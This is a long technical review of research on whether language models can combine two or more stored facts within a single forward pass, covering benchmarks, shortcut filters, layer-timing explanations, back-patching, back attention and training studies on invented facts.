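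When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers incorrectly, both numbers were still readable at the filler tokens but their sum wasn't. The model had apparently found the facts but failed to combine them. In a multi-step algebra task, the intermediate results appeared across the filler tokens in the same layer order as without filler. This supports the view that filler spreads out the ordinary computation of a single pass and doesn't add steps.

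Filler had no effect on the combined results in *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models on a wide set of tasks without written reasoning and added between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models somewhat. Filler may help mainly on tasks where the model has to recall or compute several things at once, and an average over many benchmarks would hide that benefit. Even where extra tokens do help, the resulting score doesn't measure quite the same ability as a score on immediate answers to the bare question.

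### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Two-hop questions are much easier when the prompt states both facts. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with chains of real facts from Wikidata, from one to six hops long. It used 30 relations with a single value, such as director, father and birth year, and kept 200 chains of each length. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?"

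Each model answered the questions in different conditions, always with its reasoning mode off. In one, the model had to rely on its memory, and the test included only chains whose individual facts it had all answered correctly. In another, the prompt stated the facts but replaced every real name with an invented one, so the model couldn't use its memory. Detkov and colleagues also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so a model had to follow the chain from its start and couldn't just look for a name of the right type.

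On two-hop questions, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron combined facts given in the prompt 100 percent of the time, but combined facts from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time. The models knew all the facts and could take two steps when the facts were in the prompt, so neither missing knowledge nor a general inability to take two steps can explain the difference. One possible reason is that a model can consult a sentence in the prompt from any layer, but may be able to recall a stored fact only in the layers that hold it.

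Longer chains were harder in both conditions. No model correctly answered more than 12 percent of the four-hop questions from memory. The best model succeeded at the second hop 64 percent of the time, and if it had done as well at each later hop, it would have answered about 26 percent of them. Accuracy therefore fell faster than it would have if the chance of failure were the same at each hop.

With the facts in the prompt, all three models were at least 94 percent accurate up to three hops. Kimi's accuracy then fell from 99 percent at three hops to 81, 58 and 29 percent at four, five and six. Each added hop left a smaller share of the previous accuracy (about 82, 72 and then 50 percent), so each was harder than the one before, as we would expect if the model were running out of layers. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

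In a third condition, the prompt gave the facts under their real names. Accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71 percent, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute the improvement to models using both sources together. That is plausible, but real names also bring back the associations that the invented names had removed. A model could pick the correct final entity partly because it had often seen that entity mentioned with the first one.

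The filter against shortcuts in *ImplicitHop* is weaker than the one in SOCRATES. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two non-consecutive entities have a direct link in Wikidata, and chains in which one entity's name appears in the name of an earlier one. But entities with no direct link in Wikidata can still appear together in text. For example, Wikidata may not link *Jaws* to 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, but almost any biography of him mentions both. The co-occurrence filter in SOCRATES would remove a question asking when the director of *Jaws* was born. Some of the 37 to 64 percent may therefore come from shortcuts, so the figures are better read as an upper limit on how often these models compose stored facts.

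Models can't always combine facts, even when the prompt contains all of them. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about one time in seven, so the weakest result is no better than guessing. The task is harder than following a chain because each point has three neighbours on average, so the model has to consider several paths and exclude points that are also direct neighbours.

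Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave seven short sentences to models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Three sentences stated people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last was the question. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. DeepSeek and Kimi had perfect two-hop scores on a test that also put the facts in the prompt, so the difference probably comes from the models' size and training.

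### GPT-6 Astra

The newest evidence, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is less specific to two-hop questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the model's results on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*. The model has to answer without a written chain of thought, and 31 of the benchmarks require an answer from a single forward pass. The results give the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person.

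The estimate of Astra's horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The median forecast in *Think Fast*, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for Astra is uncertain because the suite has become too easy to measure the limit of its ability. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling on 4.

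Astra's improvement is clear on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including one in which the model follows a chain of lookups. This suggests that the 2024 finding that models could rarely take a second step without writing no longer holds for the strongest models. The results don't show how often Astra combines two facts from memory when no shortcut is available, because the suite also covers puzzles and causal reasoning, and the time horizon is an average over very different tasks.

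One proposed explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. The layers that store the second fact can therefore run again after the model has identified the bridge entity. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a model trained on chains of facts could solve longer chains with each additional loop, reaching 25 hops at the tenth loop. That model was built for such chains, so the result shows that looping can make longer chains solvable but does not establish that it explains Astra's scores.

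### Why the scores can't be compared directly

The questions, filters and counting methods changed along with the models, so the rise from 8 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in 2026 doesn't reliably measure progress. The table shows how the tests differ at two hops, when the model answers from memory.

| Test | Guard against shortcuts | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES | Source and answer never share a document in public corpora; guessable questions removed | Both facts known | About 8% (best model of 2024) |
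| Greenblatt | Unrelated subjects joined by a number | All two-hop questions | 60% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Brauer and colleagues | Questions about letters in names | All questions | 61–69% without filler, 70–75% with it |
| Detkov and colleagues | No direct link in Wikidata | All single facts known | 37–64% |
| Shi | None specific to shortcuts | All 213 questions | 51–54% |

In Shi's results, three fairly small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) answered more than half of the original two-hop questions in the sample, before any editing. They did better than the best model on SOCRATES, but easier questions could explain the whole difference. Shi's questions come from a revised version of *MQuAKE*, and Ju and colleagues found that most source and answer entities in *MQuAKE* appear together in Wikipedia.

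The studies also use different denominators. Greenblatt's percentages are shares of all his questions, including those where the model didn't know one of the facts. If Gemini knew both facts for 90 percent of the questions, its 60 percent would correspond to a latent composability of 67 percent. Shi's models knew only 86 to 91 percent of the second facts, so their scores would also rise without the questions that depend on the rest. SOCRATES and *ImplicitHop* leave out questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know.

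Small differences in wording and scoring can change a result by more than ten percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 percent of Shi's questions correctly when they were phrased as sentences to complete, and 40 percent when they ended in a question mark. The reported score was 54 percent, apparently because a correct answer to either form counted as a success.

Latent composability varies widely with the questions, even when the formula is the same. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49 percent for GPT-4o, which means its latent composability was 51 percent on their four tasks. That is about six times the best overall score on SOCRATES, which came from a model of the same generation. Two of the four tasks weren't factual, one of the two factual tasks used countries as bridge entities, and Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't apply a filter like the one in SOCRATES.

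Invented facts rule out shortcuts almost completely, because no text written before the experiment can connect the entities. But they produce the lowest scores. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), small models trained on made-up biographies correctly answered 97 percent of one-hop questions but about 1 percent of two-hop questions about people whose facts they had never seen combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) likewise reports chance-level accuracy when models learned both invented facts separately through fine-tuning, a short additional round of training.

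Models in the same experiments could combine an invented fact with one learned naturally in pretraining. They could also combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. A score of zero on invented facts therefore doesn't establish how often models can combine facts without shortcuts, because how a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them.

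The most informative comparisons hold the questions fixed and change one thing. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered the same questions, so the gap between 60 and 31 percent reflects differences between the models, including how well they know the facts. The country and year questions in SOCRATES, and the two conditions in *ImplicitHop* at two hops, also allow this kind of comparison. To measure progress since 2024, researchers would have to test current models on the SOCRATES questions with the same prompts, and search again for documents that mention the source and answer together.

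## Whether the second step fails because the first finishes too late

Detkov and colleagues found that even large recent models miss many two-hop questions although they know both facts. According to the best-known explanation, which Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model finishes the first step too late. If it identifies the performer of Imagine as John Lennon only after the layers that can retrieve his marriage, it can no longer use that answer to find Yoko Ono.

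Let ℓ₁ be the layer after which a hidden state represents Lennon, and S the set of layers that can turn such a representation into the name of his spouse. The second hop can succeed only if at least one layer in S comes after ℓ₁:

$$\ell_1 < \max S$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only layers 5 to 14 can retrieve the spouse. If the model identifies Lennon at layer 9, five of those layers remain, but none remain if it takes until layer 16. Retrieval may take several layers in a row, so it could fail even if the model identifies Lennon before layer 14.

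Biran and colleagues mention another way the first hop could be late. Attention may carry information from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt before the model has identified Lennon. The upper layers could then hold the fact about his marriage and still fail, because they never receive a representation of Lennon as input.

### Three stages in six models

The experiments used LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion). Each model was tested on two samples from a set of 82,020 questions, after removing those it could answer from only part of the prompt. One sample has 172 to 656 questions, depending on the model, for which the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. The other has 202 to 595 questions that the model got wrong although it answered both single hops correctly.

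They used Patchscopes to find the first layer where the bridge entity could be decoded at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine"), and the first layer where the answer could be decoded at the last token of the prompt ("is"). To find when information moves between the two tokens, they blocked attention between them in windows of seven layers and looked for traces of the bridge entity at "is". The table gives the average layer for each stage, with correct answers before the slash and failures after it.

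| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity appears | Information moves | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
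| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In all six models, the stages of a correct answer came in the expected order. The bridge entity appeared first, then information moved to the end of the prompt, and then the answer appeared there. In the upper layers, MLPs pushed the model toward its answer more often than attention did, which suggests that these layers do hold some facts.

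The failures only modestly support the hypothesis. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the model failed than when it answered correctly. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences of less than one layer could easily be noise. Only LLaMA 3 8B has a large delay relative to its depth, at 3 layers out of 32.

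These averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. It found the entity in 41 to 78 percent of failures and 46 to 75 percent of correct answers. The entity was therefore available in many failures, usually at about the normal layer. In the others, the model may not have identified it at all, rather than identifying it late.

Failures and correct answers differ more in when information moves. In five of the six models, information reached the last token between 2 and 9 layers earlier in failures than in correct answers. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it moved on average before the bridge entity had appeared. This would fit the idea that attention collects information from "Imagine" too soon. However, the test for correct answers required that blocking attention make the answer wrong, while for failures any change in the generated text counted.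 A model is probably less confident in its wrong answers, so a slight disturbance in an early layer may be enough to change them.

Patchscopes also found the correct answer at the last token in 33 to 65 percent of failures. The model may not have computed the answer in those runs, because Patchscopes can complete a lookup that the original run did not. Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state into every layer of the second prompt, so a state that contained Lennon and the request for a spouse could pass through the lower layers again and produce Ono.

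### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues used the same effect deliberately in an experiment they call back-patching. They run the Imagine prompt and save one token's hidden state after, for example, layer 15. They then run the prompt again, replacing that token's hidden state at layer 5 with the saved one. If the saved state already represents Lennon, the layers that store facts about him can now use it.

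They did this separately for the last token of the source entity and the last token of the prompt. They counted a failure as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the correct answer.

| Model | Failures tested | Repaired at the source entity | Repaired at the last token | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% | 780 |
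| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% | 630 |

The last column shows why these rates are hard to interpret. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs in which the target is lower than the source, and one success among them is enough. If each of n pairs had an independent chance p of producing the right answer by accident, the share of repaired failures would be

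$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each of the 496 pairs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 39 percent of the time, the same as the result for LLaMA 3 8B at the source entity. Neighbouring pairs have similar effects, so there are far fewer than 496 independent attempts, and the chance per attempt would have to be higher. A higher chance is plausible because the model knows both facts and the right answer may already be its second choice, so almost any disturbance could make it the first.

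Neither the paper nor its appendices report a chance baseline. Biran and colleagues could have controlled for chance by copying in states from unrelated prompts, or by choosing one pair of layers on half of the failures and testing it on the other half. Their finding that back-patching kept all the correct answers correct doesn't rule out chance, since it also requires only one successful pair, and copying a state down by a single layer changes very little.

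Some of the results are evidence against pure luck. LLaMA 3 70B has more than six times as many layer pairs as Pythia 6.9B, but a lower repair rate at the source entity. The successful pairs also form a pattern. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. At the source entity, most successes came from states in the lower layers, where models normally complete the first hop. Biran and colleagues think the extra layers gave the model a better chance of completing it. If so, many of these repairs helped the model identify Lennon, rather than moving a finished but late representation of him to an earlier layer.

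The survey by Pan and colleagues nevertheless reports that many failures stem from a delayed first hop and that back-patching can correct them. Fixing the layers in advance would be a stricter test. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source layer five layers above the target and found that two-hop accuracy was highest when the source was around layers 10 to 12. Widening the distance between the two layers improved accuracy at first. These results show that the choice of layers matters, but not how many of the repairs in the table would still work if the layers had to be chosen in advance.

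### Photographs as a first hop

Models that process images can be asked the same question with either a name or a photograph. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked questions such as which country the pictured glacier is in. The model has to recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier before it can recall Argentina, so recognition is the first hop. They kept only images that the model could identify when asked, and compared its accuracy with that of the text-only model it was built from, which received the name instead of the image.

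Venhoff and colleagues found that 11 of 14 models were less accurate with images. The three LLaVA models they examined closely lost 36 to 44 percent of their accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 7 percent and Gemma 3 12B lost none. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states at each layer. The classifiers did poorly until the middle or late layers in the LLaVA models but did well from the start in Gemma and Qwen, as the timing hypothesis predicts. However, the Gemma and Qwen models also had much more training on images, which could help in other ways.

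Back-patching repaired few of these failures. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They copied the image tokens' states from one fixed block of layers to an earlier block, which recovered 13 percent of the answers on average. Copying in the text-only model's early MLP outputs for the name recovered 35 percent at the best-scoring position and 16 percent at a random position. The random version isn't a pure chance baseline, since it still supplies facts about the right object. But it did slightly better than back-patching, so the 13 percent repair rate is hard to interpret by itself.

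*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested whether back-patching helps only because it gives a model more computation. It compared back-patching image tokens with back-patching equivalent text prompts, where the input should already be in a usable form. Back-patching usually helped more with images. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, however, the image gains were minimal, and the text control did better in more than half of the layer settings. Venhoff and colleagues found the object's identity in early layers of Gemma 3 12B, so in that model there may have been no delay for back-patching to correct.

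### How long the second hop can use the bridge entity

Shi tested the timing more directly by inserting the right entity at different layers. In our example, he would replace the hidden state of "Imagine" after layer t in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with the state of "John Lennon" after the same layer in the neutral sentence "This is about John Lennon". If enough layers remain to use Lennon, the model's answers should improve.

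| Model | Accuracy without insertion | Best accuracy with insertion | Accuracy with the entity named | Layers where insertion works best | Layer at which reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 | 26 |

The accuracies are low because Shi didn't remove questions whose second fact the model doesn't know. Even so, early insertion achieved about 60 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy when the prompt named the entity. Accuracy fell as the insertion moved to later layers, until it was hardly better than with no insertion. The contrast was greater in an experiment on Qwen3-4B with an invented relation. Insertion in layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10 to 80 percent, while insertion from layer 24 onward never raised it above 17 percent.

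This is good evidence that the model needs the bridge entity by a certain layer. It also fits a result in *Hopping Too Late* fairly well. For LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct answers and 11.9 in failures, and Shi's insertions worked best up to layer 10. The match is suggestive, but Shi used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and most of the other models show no comparable delay.

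The last column of the table comes from a second test, on questions that the models answered correctly. Shi stopped all later tokens from attending to the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, from a given layer onward. He defined the end of reading as the earliest layer from which this blocking left at least 90 percent of the answers correct. Blocking from early layers removed only 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers. The other correct answers must have come through other tokens, or from a guess or an association that doesn't need the blocked token.

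The models were therefore still using that token many layers after insertion had stopped working well. Insertion may have stopped working earlier because lookup takes several layers, so an entity that appears at layer 15 gets read but not fully processed. It may also be because Shi took the inserted state from the same layer of the neutral sentence. In the upper layers, that state may mostly represent the next word after "John Lennon", which might not help at any layer.

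*Patchscopes* (2024) reports a similar limit but explains it differently. The researchers inserted the result of the first hop into a prompt for the second, using Vicuna 13B and 46 questions whose facts the model had learned. Inserting into layers 6 to 16 worked best. The researchers think late insertion fails because by then the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last token. If they are right, the upper layers would fail even with the necessary facts stored there.

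When researchers write the second fact into early layers, the first step clearly can finish too late for the model to use it. The earlier results with PMET and ROME showed this, and Shi found the same with AlphaEdit, another method that changes early MLPs. The edited models answered 30 to 58 percent of two-hop questions when the edit changed only the first hop, and 6 to 12 percent when it changed only the second. But editing methods may not put facts in the same place that training put the model's other facts.

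The layer at which the first hop finishes may also depend on how much the model has memorised. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ordinary single-pass models were trained on invented biographies. A fact reached half its final readability 65 percent of the way through the layers in models that had learned 20,000 people, and 92 percent of the way through in models that had learned 100,000.

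### Late, or in the wrong form

The bridge entity could also be present at the right time but in a form that the second hop can't use. Shi studied this in models that had learned a new fact through fine-tuning. He taught a model that gelato comes from Portugal, then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome". After learning that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. The models stated the new facts correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions that depended on them.

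Shi compared the hidden state at the bridge's token, h, with the state that the original model has when it reads the entity's name in the neutral sentence, e:

$$d = \frac{\lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state moved slightly away from the new entity, with the median distance rising from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 after it. After fine-tuning, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 38 percent of questions, compared with 23 percent before. In most cases, then, the later layers still received a state closer to Italy, even though the model would answer "Portugal" if asked directly. The 23 percent shows that the measure is noisy, because nothing should have moved those states toward the new entity before fine-tuning.

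Replacing only this hidden state with the model's own state for the new entity, in a suitable layer, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55 percent. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. Back-patching lacks such a control. The result shows that the fine-tuned models could still do the second hop but weren't getting the right input for it.

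We can't tell from these results alone whether the input was late or in the wrong form. Shi thinks fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, where the model learns to produce "Portugal". If a state representing Portugal formed at layer 26, it would be too late, and measurements that end at layer 24 would miss it.

Shi also varied the form while keeping the layer fixed. He developed a training method, LEGIBLE, that adds the distance d to the training objective, so that the state for "the country where gelato originated" becomes similar to that for "Portugal" in the neutral sentence. This raised accuracy on the two-hop questions from 30 percent to between 62 and 71 percent in the three models. He then replaced the target with the output vector for the same entity, the direction that makes a model output the entity's name, and kept the weight of the added term and the training phrases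 the same. Accuracy was only 22 to 23 percent.

So the right entity in the right layer isn't enough if its representation is suitable only for output. This is the clearest evidence that form matters independently of timing. Timing matters too, since the same training worked less well at layer 10 than at layer 24. After training at layer 10, the state had drifted away from the new entity again by layer 24, while the models were still using it. A more direct test would copy a fine-tuned model's own late state for the bridge into an early layer. If the model then answered "Lisbon", the only problem with its representation of Portugal was that it formed too late.

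### How much an early bridge entity repairs

Fine-tuned facts are a special case, and the hypothesis of Biran and colleagues is about facts learned in ordinary training. Shi also inserted the bridge entity into unedited models on questions about their original facts. Accuracy rose from 51 to 68 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 43 to 57 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 45 to 58 percent in Qwen3-8B. The net gain equals between a quarter and a third of the failures. This seems a better estimate of how many failures a timely and usable bridge entity would repair than the back-patching rates, because Shi supplied the correct entity at a chosen layer and didn't search for a pair of layers that worked. Some of the remaining failures involve second facts that the models don't know.

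The gain was smaller on another set of 758 questions, such as where a work's author died, with accuracy rising from 27 to 39 percent when the author was inserted at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B. Shi tried to find a general correction by fitting a linear map from the model's usual states at the bridge to its states for the named authors, but the map didn't help with authors left out of the fitting. A single map might have worked if all the bridge entities were in the same wrong form, so the problem seems to differ from fact to fact.

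Retraining on known facts with LEGIBLE did help. Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on first-hop facts it could already recall, then asked 50 two-hop questions that the original model had failed even though it could recall both facts. The retrained models answered 74 percent correctly, compared with 18 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. The sample is small and another language model judged the answers, but the retraining added no new information, so missing knowledge can't explain the original failures. The training also changed lower layers, so the retrained models may have represented the bridge entity earlier as well as better.

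### When the bridge entity wins

Another explanation is that the model does find the answer but gives the bridge entity because the bridge entity has a higher score. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions about people, using prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. Of three possible answers, the correct one scored highest in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) in 42.4 percent, and the person reached by skipping the first hop (Mozart's own wife, Constanze) in 5.3 percent.

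Word order contributes to this. In a transformer language model, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at "mother" is identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In the upper layers, that state favors "Maria" as the output. Yu and colleagues found that in failures, the end of the prompt draws heavily on this state at around layer 28 of 32, which raises Maria's score. The last few layers then raise Leopold's score a little, but not by as much.

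They describe this as only partly consistent with hopping too late. Maria arrives after many of the layers that could have used her, but the remaining layers still contain some of the necessary knowledge. Models also give the bridge entity as the answer in other experiments. After fine-tuning, such answers made up 25 to 56 percent of the errors on Shi's two-hop questions. Unlike those questions, the Imagine prompt puts both relations before the song, so the same interference may be weaker there.

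Liu and colleagues also found that in failures the answer's signal at the last token was often weak or no stronger than the bridge entity's. They think the early layers had not recalled enough about the answer. On this view, back-patching works because it gives those layers a richer context for recalling the answer, whether or not the model resolved the bridge entity late. The repair rates fit both this explanation and a late first step.

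### Letting lower layers use higher ones

Yu and colleagues designed a new component, back attention, to let lower layers use what higher layers have computed. A token's state at a low layer, h_s, determines what to look for, and the information comes from higher layers, h_t, instead of from the same layer:

$$B = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W_q)(h_t W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_v W_o$$

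The four W matrices are new and must be trained, and d′ is their internal dimension. The model first runs normally to produce all the hidden states. It then adds B to the low layer's input and runs again from there. This resembles back-patching, except that the component learns which tokens and layers to copy from, without a search for a successful pair on each question.

Researchers added a component called back attention at the sixth layer of four existing models and trained only the new parameters. Accuracy on two-hop questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8 to 42.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5 to 37.0 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 8.8 to 40.1 percent in Mistral 7B. In the Mozart example, the trained component copied information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into the sixth layer at the last token, as expected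 if the second step fails because the first finishes too late.

The gains are large, but they aren't specific to facts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 21.1 to 88.9 percent. The second run through the layers gives the model more computation for any task, and the modified models also received training that the originals didn't. Comparing a model before and after the change can't separate these effects from the benefit of having the bridge entity available earlier.

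Yu and colleagues trained the same component at different layers of the original Llama 7B on sums of three numbers. Without the component, the model answered 67.1 percent of the sums correctly. Accuracy peaked at 93.2 percent with the component at the sixth layer, then declined steadily as they moved it higher. The training was the same at every layer, so the decline suggests that the number of layers left to run affects accuracy. Repeating the comparison on two-hop questions would show whether the benefit disappears above the layers where Shi found that inserted entities stop working.

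## When training produces composition and when it produces memorised answers

Ordinary training often leaves a model unable to combine facts it knows. Inserting the intermediate entity or running the layers a second time can help a trained model, but neither explains why this happens. Researchers study the cause by training transformers on invented facts, so that a correct answer to an unseen two-hop question should mean that the model combined the two facts.

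### Memorised combinations come first

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on single facts and on some of the two-hop questions that follow from them, and kept other two-hop questions for testing. The models soon answered all the training questions but failed on the test questions, so they had only memorised the training answers. After much longer training on the same data, they began to answer the test questions too, a delayed generalisation called grokking. By then the models had formed a circuit that works out the bridge entity in the lower layers and looks up the second fact in the upper layers.

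*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same change in an eight-layer model. After 3,000 training steps, the logit lens showed the answer in the model's hidden states although the bridge entity had not clearly formed, as we would expect from a factual shortcut. After 100,000 steps, the bridge entity appeared first and the answer followed in later layers. The OLMo checkpoints showed only that a model usually learns a combination after its single facts, so they couldn't establish whether this change occurs.

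Wang and colleagues attribute the shift from memorising to composing to efficiency. Training usually includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's weights, so in the long run it favours solutions that need less storage. The eight-layer model's training data contains 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 of those facts. A model that memorises everything has to store all 313,600 items. A model that composes has to store only 78,000, with the 40,000 facts in its lower layers for the first hop and a second copy of the 38,000 in its upper layers for the second. Memorising probably still comes first because a model can learn each answer separately, while a composing circuit is useful only once both halves work.

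If efficiency drives the change, models should compose only when there are many combinations for each fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that Wang and colleagues saw grokking only above about 5.4 trained combinations per fact. But by the rough count above, the two solutions would need equal storage at one combination per fact, so efficiency explains the direction of the effect better than it explains the threshold. The public two-hop question set 2WikiMultiHopQA has only about 0.5 combinations per fact. When another group added links to raise the figure to 6.25, their model learned to answer new combinations.

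### Why the second fact needs practice

The eight-layer model's data has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the model saw every fact on its own during training. Of these facts, 38,000 also appeared in two-hop training questions. We call these practised and the other 2,000 isolated. A two-hop question can combine practised and isolated facts in four ways, which the paper labels with I for practised and O for isolated. The table gives the final accuracy for the ordinary model and a looped version.

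| Test | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| OI | isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| IO | practised | isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| OO | isolated | isolated | about 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model failed whenever the second fact was isolated, even after 3.5 million training steps. For example, if John Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono were an isolated fact, the model would answer "Yoko Ono" when asked for Lennon's spouse, but not when asked for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, even if it had worked out that Lennon performed the song.

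Ye and colleagues had found this pattern a year earlier and tested its cause more narrowly. They kept some facts from ever being the second hop of a training question. The model then failed every test question that had one of these facts as its second hop, although it had seen them as first hops. Adding the facts to the training data on their own didn't help. In other runs, the more often a fact was a second hop in training, the earlier the model learned to use it that way in new questions.

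When Ye and colleagues left out all the single facts and trained only on two-hop questions, the model still learned to answer new combinations, though much later. In a run where they left out some single facts but kept the two-hop questions built on them, the model correctly answered the missing single facts at the end of training. Single-fact training therefore teaches a model to name the bridge entity, which speeds up composition, but it does not teach the model to start another lookup from that entity.

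An isolated first fact causes less trouble because of how these prompts are written. They give the source entity, then the first relation, then the second, as in "Imagine, performer, spouse". As with "mother" in the Mozart prompts, the hidden state at "performer" is identical in the single fact and the two-hop question, so training on one shapes the other. Even so, the model could answer two-hop questions with an isolated first fact when 20 percent of the facts were isolated, but not when 50 or 70 percent were. This explanation also may not apply to ordinary English. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", "spouse" comes first, so the hidden state at "Imagine" differs from the one in "The performer of Imagine is".

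Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first facts illusory, because the representations of isolated facts line up with those of practised ones as a side effect of the training data. This seems too harsh, because even if the alignment is a side effect, the model forms the bridge entity from a fact it has never combined with another and uses it to find the right answer, which is what composition means here.

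### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces the failure to how the model's layers divide the work. When the model reads a single fact such as "John Lennon, spouse", its lower layers already find Yoko Ono. The upper layers only have to turn a representation of Ono into the output "Yoko Ono", so they aren't trained to look up a spouse. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Lennon, and the upper layers have to look up his spouse. They have learned to do this for facts practised as the second hop, but not for facts seen only in isolation.

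To test this, the researchers fitted one matrix W that predicts the final hidden state at the relation's token from the state after layer 5:

$$h^{8} \approx W\,h^{5}$$

The prediction was nearly perfect for single facts, so the upper layers were doing something close to a fixed translation. It was clearly worse for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

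Blocking attention gave a similar result. When the relation's token could not attend to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the model still answered most single-fact questions correctly. When the second relation's token could not attend to the bridge entity's position in the same layers, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to almost zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but barely affected two-hop questions.

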